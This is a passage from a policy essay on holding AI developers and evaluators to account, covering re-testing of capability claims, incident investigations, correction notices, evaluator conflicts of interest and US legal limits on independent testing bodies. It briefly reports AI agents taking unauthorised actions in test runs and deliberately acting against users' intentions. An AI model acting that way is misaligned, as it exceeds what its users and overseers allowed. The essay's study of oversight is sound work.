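If both set-ups drew out the same ability, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand pairs of tests. The developer's figure is accurate, but readers can no longer rely on the conclusion drawn from it. The interval around that figure already reached the threshold before the body got involved.

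A second test is still necessary because the body may have made mistakes too. Its tools might have leaked hints to the model, or its graders might have been too lenient. The second test should also use more trials. If the model still succeeded 31% of the time over 400 new trials, the confidence interval would narrow to about 27% to 36%.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors register the question, the measure and the criteria for success before seeing any results. This matters as much for the body as for the developer, because a body that has announced a suspicion has a reason to confirm it. They also suggest adding canary data to the test, which are distinctive markers that later reveal whether a developer has trained a model on it.

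Re-testing can be dangerous. In the July tests behind the AI Security Institute's incident report, agents took unauthorised action in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review. The institute found no resulting harm, and the rate doesn't apply to ordinary products, which keep their safeguards on. The unauthorised actions are still a good reason to have a second team check the test environment before similar runs.

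### When a re-test isn't enough

Rerunning a benchmark won't explain why a model did something nobody expected. GovAI recommends compulsory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules don't require such investigations. In 2024, CSET proposed a dedicated agency for this work.

METR wants such an investigation to examine both what happened and whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, according to The Decoder. Investigators would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

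Investigators also need to decide for themselves which dates to examine. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack to events over 18 days, which excluded the warning signs from May.

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower inquiry could give the public basic facts sooner. Its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. A body could not realistically investigate all of them in depth, so it should reserve full investigations for the most serious cases and those nobody can explain.

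### Hearing the developer's reply

The developer should see the draft findings before they become final. Brundage and colleagues propose letting it correct factual errors, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions at fixed points. The final record would include its replies where appropriate, and disputes could go to arbitration without significantly delaying the rest of the audit. The EU's rules similarly give a developer at least 21 days to respond before it is fined.

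A reply can change the result. Suppose the developer in the invented case discovers that the body counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded, while its own test allowed one. If the attempts are independent and each has a 12% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is:

1 − 0.88³ ≈ 0.32

The body's 31% would then be roughly what the developer's own figure implies, and the better tools would have added almost nothing. The report might still need a correction, because an attacker can also try three times. But the fault would be that the report didn't explain what the score meant, not that the developer failed to elicit the model's ability.

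The body should accept the developer's corrections of fact but not its requests to soften a conclusion. Repeated rounds of comments tend to blur that distinction, so one round is usually enough.

### Choosing a response

A body's response should reflect both how dangerous the situation is and how the developer behaved, because a careful developer can have a dangerous model and a dishonest one can mislead readers about a fairly safe model.

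| What the body has established | Response |
|---|---|
| The report omits a test condition, but its conclusion holds | A private request to add the condition |
| The conclusion doesn't hold under stronger testing, and nothing suggests that the developer knew | A correction notice and a second test |
| The developer repeats the claim after the notice | A binding order, and a penalty if it refuses |
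| The developer had a contrary result and left it out | A penalty as well as a correction |
| The model poses a serious and continuing danger | A restriction or halt, however honest the developer was |

The invented case belongs in the second row, assuming the body allowed one attempt per task, as the developer did. A penalty would be premature because the developer's figure was accurate for the test it described, and a difference in elicitation isn't evidence of dishonesty.

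This would change if the developer had already run its own test with better tools, seen the model succeed in 29 of 100 trials, and published only the 12. It would then have known that its conclusion was doubtful, and SB 53's good-faith exception would be very hard to claim. The body could find that earlier run only in the developer's records, not by re-testing, so it should secure the records first.

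Punishing developers only for what they knew can reward them for not looking for problems. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results may similarly deter some developers from testing rigorously. The correction notice partly solves this, because once it has described a stronger method, a developer that uses the weak one again can't plausibly claim ignorance. The body should treat the repetition as negligence. Kolt and colleagues support legal sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting.

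They also propose safe harbours, which would protect a company from liability arising from taking part in the reporting system. GovAI wants governments to pilot these to encourage candid, early reports. The protection should cover an incident that a company reports promptly, but not a misleading statement it had already published about the same model. Otherwise a company could deceive its customers for months and then escape a penalty by confessing just before the body found out.

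Regulators often stop at the mildest response, as the FDA has with missing trial results. A body can avoid this by announcing in advance what will follow, and by when, if a developer ignores a notice.

### Publishing the result and following up

A correction notice should be short enough for a customer to read. In the invented case, it could state that the developer's 12% success rate came from using its own tools and prompts, that the model succeeded in 31% of trials with stronger ones, and that the conclusion about the threshold is unsupported until a second test is complete. The notice should appear at the top of the system card and beside the claim on any launch page. The Office for Statistics Regulation got NHS England to display a similarly prominent warning.

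How much detail to share depends on the reader. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* suggests telling the public whether the developer has paused access, why there is an investigation, who is conducting it and when the next update will come. Officials and independent evaluators may need much more. Details that would let someone repeat an attack should go only to people who need them to fix the problem. Any secrecy should rest on a specific risk, because "commercially sensitive" is too vague to justify hiding a failed safety test indefinitely. The body should later review any decision to keep information secret.

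Many interventions end when the body publishes its finding, even if nobody has fixed the problem. GovAI recommends that developers be required to plan how they will fix failures, that someone check whether they carry out those plans, and that other companies learn the lessons. Kolt and colleagues propose sharing information about risks and safeguards only with developers that contribute their own, and giving commercially sensitive details only to government. Excluding developers that don't contribute gives companies a reason to take part, but the rule shouldn't apply to urgent dangers, because withholding a warning about a shared flaw from a company also endangers its users.

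The body has to keep its findings up to date. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings lapse automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold. A correction notice should therefore name the model version and safeguards it covers, and the body should repeat the test if either changes. The notice should still apply if the developer only renames the model. If the model passes the second test, the body should withdraw the notice as prominently as it published it.

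## Who holds the intervening body to account?

An outside body whose published findings can damage a developer needs someone to check its work. It may get a result wrong, grow too close to the developers, come under political control, or exceed its legal powers. Safeguards against these failures can conflict, because a rule that protects the body from politicians may also protect it from deserved criticism.

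### Publishing its own mistakes

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its time-horizon estimates. METR (2026) explains that it finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's results on about 230 tasks:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and σ converts the result into a probability. METR meant to choose the *h* and β that best fitted the data, but its code also subtracted a penalty that grew with β², which made every curve too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

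The fix cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, so a published figure of 15 hours could fall to 12. If a law had imposed extra duties at 14 hours, it would have applied to that model by mistake.

The error was smaller than the uncertainty METR had already disclosed, since its confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. Leaving out the publicly available tasks has a larger effect than the error on Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon falls from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. But readers can see from a wide interval that a figure could be too high or too low, whereas the error raised the figures for all the strongest models. In January, METR (2026) had published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision.

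METR voluntarily explained the cause, the effect and the remaining doubts, and linked to the analysis code and raw data on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page so outsiders can refit the curves. California's AB 1405 will require registered auditors to list an audit's limitations, but not mistakes they discover later.

Evaluators should have a duty to correct any mistake that could have changed a reader's decision, perhaps within five working days of confirming it. The correction should give the recalculated results and appear wherever the original finding did. Evaluators should also alert any regulator or developer that relied on the finding.

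Under this duty, developers could use a small correction to discredit a sound finding, and an evaluator that feared a lawsuit might keep quiet about its mistakes. American courts generally don't accept a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, and a similar rule could protect evaluators that correct their mistakes promptly.

### Ties to the developers

An oversight body can come to serve the industry it oversees without being bribed. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack took no payment from OpenAI, but they admitted that worry about future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls.

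Staff movement also ties evaluators to developers. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and that some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. AI companies and safety officials respond that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging what models can do. Someone who built Anthropic's tests probably knows where they are weak, but may also have friends at the company, own shares in it or hope to return.

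A cooling-off period works best against an evaluator's hope of a future job with the developer, so it should apply after an evaluation as well as before. AB 1405 has no waiting period after an audit. For people who join from a developer, it would usually be enough to sell their shares and not work on their former employer's models for a year. They could work on other companies' models from their first day.

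Keeping departing evaluators out of their best-paid jobs is expensive. If five left a public body each year and it paid each of them $200,000 to wait 12 months, it would spend $1 million a year, a tenth of the American testing centre's annual budget. A body that didn't pay for the wait would have trouble recruiting.

Cooling-off rules do nothing about evaluators' dependence on developers for access. Addressing that requires a legal right to test. Until evaluators have that right, they could at least publish every refusal of access and every shortened test, though a developer might respond by inviting no evaluators.

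### Do the leading evaluators think too much alike?

Curi reported a complaint about ties between effective altruism and evaluators such as METR. The complaint goes beyond guilt by association, because evaluators who share friends, funders and a view of which dangers matter may choose similar tests and overlook the same faults. Suppose two evaluators each miss a fault 30% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they use the same methods, that could rise to nearly 30%, and people would trust their agreement far more than they should.

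The cruder charge that these evaluators exaggerate the danger has less support. METR's correction lowered its estimates for the newest models, and in June METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. The critics also point to ties with developers, which would tend to bias results toward understating the danger.

Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations don't measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary with the prompt. His company sells evaluations, so he has an interest in finding fault with other evaluations. Still, he may well notice gaps that people who share a background miss.

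The best approach is to include at least one evaluator with different funders and methods in every important assessment, and to make all evaluators disclose their funding. A second evaluator adds cost, however, and a good one may not be available. Screening people for their beliefs instead would be intrusive and would exclude many of the few qualified candidates. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. This would provide variety, but fierce competitors have obvious reasons to find fault or steal ideas.

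### Political control of the American testing centre

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department. In April 2026 the Trump administration forced out its director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. The administration was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time. In February the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company for refusing to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

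Previous work for a developer can be a conflict of interest. But the news reports mention no rule that barred Burns, and the centre could have taken the milder step of keeping him out of decisions about Anthropic. A written rule covering former staff of every developer would have protected the centre from capture and made it harder to dismiss someone over a political quarrel.

His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Arvind Raman, who heads the centre's parent institute, became acting director (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

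The centre also lost influence over policy. In July the White House left it out of Gold Eagle, an initiative to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House staff member, repeats reports that the centre's staff were under a stop-work order for much of the period after Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, and could not talk to other agencies. The essay opens with a disclaimer that it doesn't give OpenAI's views, and OpenAI had a model under government restrictions at the time. These are reasons for some caution about the account, although other reports confirm that Burns was forced out.

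By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) adds that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

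No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a change if the centre doesn't publish.

Representative Jay Obernolte wants Congress to make the centre a permanent unit by law. The law should also require it to publish its findings by a fixed deadline and to disclose any political instructions about them. These requirements could make developers more reluctant to share models voluntarily, and they wouldn't stop a president from choosing a compliant director.

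### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an independent body

On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court made it much harder to protect federal regulators from dismissal by the president. By law, a president could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya because their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine justices held that this protection was unconstitutional.

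The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, enforces them in its own proceedings and sues companies. A federal AI regulator that could order corrections, impose fines or halt a model would almost certainly be using executive power too. Congress could still create such a regulator, but the president could dismiss its leaders at will.

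Congress may have more freedom with a body that only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court left open the possibility that Congress could protect an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", and noted that powers "of an investigative and informative nature" may simply help Congress do its work. A federal body that tested models by consent and reported to Congress would have a reasonable claim to this protection. The claim would be weaker if the body could force companies to hand over documents, because the majority discussed the FTC's investigations as part of that agency's executive role.

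The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, is a possible model. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. Congress could set up a testing body with similar protection and give a separate regulator under the president the power to act on its findings. The regulator might ignore the findings, but it would have to do so in public.

The majority argued for presidential control because voters need to know whom to blame. In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that the ruling would upset agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on nonpartisan expertise, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In AI safety, the majority's argument is stronger for a decision to halt a model, which requires weighing risks against benefits, than for a finding of fact. For example, a finding that a model succeeded in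 31 of 100 trials shouldn't depend on who is president.

The ruling's reach is uncertain. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that some of its language could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees, which would include the scientists who run tests. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the day it decided *Slaughter*, the Court also ruled that the administration had failed to let a Federal Reserve governor argue her case before dismissing her. But the *Slaughter* majority suggested that the central bank may be special because it follows a tradition that began with the country's earliest national banks, and a new AI agency would have no such history.

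FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson already has two roles that could conflict. His agency is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, which may require him to punish AI companies, but he also helps to lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which requires him to help them succeed. The force is meant to keep America ahead in AI, and its leaders report to the president and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. There is no public sign that Ferguson's role on the force has affected the investigation.

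*Slaughter* interprets the federal Constitution, so it doesn't settle whether a governor can dismiss the head of a state body. California and New York could therefore give their AI overseers stronger protection from dismissal than Congress can give federal officials, as far as their own constitutions allow.

### When voluntary testing becomes licensing

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary testing programme for frontier models. Hyperdimensional argues that it became a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI apparently limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it, so the essay predicted that officials would keep refusing until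 a standard existed.

A delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. If that period lasts about 17 weeks, a three-week block takes up roughly a sixth of it. Hyperdimensional also argues on safety grounds that developers need large-scale use to find out whether their safeguards work, and that keeping powerful models for the government and a few large companies would concentrate power.

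The prediction was too pessimistic. According to NDTV, the Commerce Secretary lifted the restrictions on Anthropic after nearly three weeks and said the company had addressed the government's concerns. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. But the complaint about unclear rules still stands, because other developers couldn't tell from the quick reversal what they would need to do.

Testing is voluntary only if a developer can refuse it and still release the model. If officials can retaliate with an export order, the developer has little choice. The essay accepts that catastrophic risks are real and that the government must address them, so it argues for clear rules rather than no testing.

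A fair procedure would require the government to publish its criteria in advance but keep dangerous test questions secret. The government would also have to decide by a deadline, give written reasons for any restriction and allow a quick appeal. If it missed a deadline of, say, 30 days, the developer could go ahead, which would stop officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. The clock should start only when the developer's evidence is complete, because otherwise developers would benefit from supplying it late. One drawback of publishing the criteria is that developers will aim to pass them and may neglect dangers they don't cover.

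### An auditor of auditors

The "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026 would presumably decide who is competent to audit, inspect auditors' work and withdraw accreditation from those who audit badly. California has part of this system, since its Government Operations Agency will be able to remove auditors from the state's registry. But the agency will rely largely on complaints, and a developer is unlikely to complain that its auditor was too lenient.

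An overseer should therefore repeat some audits at random. Suppose that ten developers each have one AAL-2 audit a year at $1 million, and the overseer repeats two of them in full for $2 million. If one of the ten audits is bad every year, the chance that the overseer picks it at least once in five years is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The prospect of a second team finding a fault is a deterrent for an auditor that wants a long career, but it is useless in the year of a disaster. It also assumes that the second team can recognise the fault, which is doubtful for dangers that nobody knows how to measure.

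Holding an overseer to account doesn't require an endless chain of auditors. A legislature can question it, a court can overturn its decisions, and outsiders can repeat the work it publishes. But officials above the overseer could still weaken it, as the recent replacement of most of the board that oversees America's financial auditors suggests. The Supreme Court had already removed one of that board's protections in 2010, because its members and the officials above them were both protected from dismissal.

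A private overseer seems to avoid this problem. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an independent, industry-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The body would supervise his company, so he has an interest in who leads it.

American law limits how much public power such a body could have. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, it upheld a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided them. In 2025 it allowed a private company to help run a telecommunications fund, again because the federal regulator had the final say. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the government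 had reviewed the decision.

A private AI overseer could therefore run tests, draft standards and recommend penalties, but a federal agency would have to control any binding decision. After *Slaughter*, the president would control that agency. The private body could avoid this control only by offering voluntary accreditation, and it would then have no power over developers that choose unaccredited auditors.

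Scott Kupor, vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, has suggested a simpler arrangement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Independent auditors could report to a developer's board, while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and enforce the law. This avoids giving public power to a private body, but officials might never learn which audits need verifying unless the auditors also report to them.

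### Comparing the instruments of accountability

| Instrument | Where it helps most | Main weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Political pressure on leaders | Little use for federal bodies with executive power; can protect a poor leader |
| Protected budget | Political pressure through funding | Less reason to avoid waste |
| Published methods | Errors and hidden bias | Developers can train for the test |
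| Reports to a legislature | Silence and neglect | Legislators may ignore them or pursue party interests |
| Appeal to a court | Overreach | Slow, and mainly useful to developers |
| Liability for negligent audits | Careless work | Vague reports and fewer auditors |

Publishing methods is the best first step because it costs little and requires no new agency. It lets outsiders find errors and judge whether evaluators' shared beliefs have affected their results. A duty to report to a legislature would add a safeguard that the American centre lacks. Congress can already ask why the centre stopped publishing, but a legal deadline for publication would make failing to publish a breach of the law.

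Fixed terms offer little protection if a government can cut the body's budget instead. A levy on large developers could protect the budget if the law set the rate and no developer could withhold payment. Charging ten companies $1 million a year each would double the American centre's funding. The law should still require outside audits of the spending, since a guaranteed income makes waste easier.

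A developer has the money and motive to appeal a harsh finding, but there may be no one with the legal right to appeal a lenient one. A legislature could partly fix this by letting downstream companies and independent researchers demand written reasons when a body declines to act. The legislature would have to limit repeated requests, because answering them could take up all of a small office's time.

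Negligence liability is a limited check on auditors because the people harmed by a bad audit often can't sue. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court generally limited negligence claims against financial auditors to their clients, with a narrower claim for people the auditor meant to influence. If a court treated AI auditors the same way, a hospital that bought a dangerous model after reading a public audit report might have no case. The developer could sue, but would have little reason to do so over a favourable report.

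Unlimited liability to everyone would be worse. A firm that charged $1 million for an audit could face claims for hundreds of millions, so it would either refuse the work or write a report too vague to rely on. A cap of ten times the fee, with no cap for dishonesty or recklessness, would be more reasonable. A fee-based cap wouldn't work for METR, which takes no fee from AI companies. Non-profits would need a fixed cap and insurance, and somebody other than the developer would have to pay the premiums.
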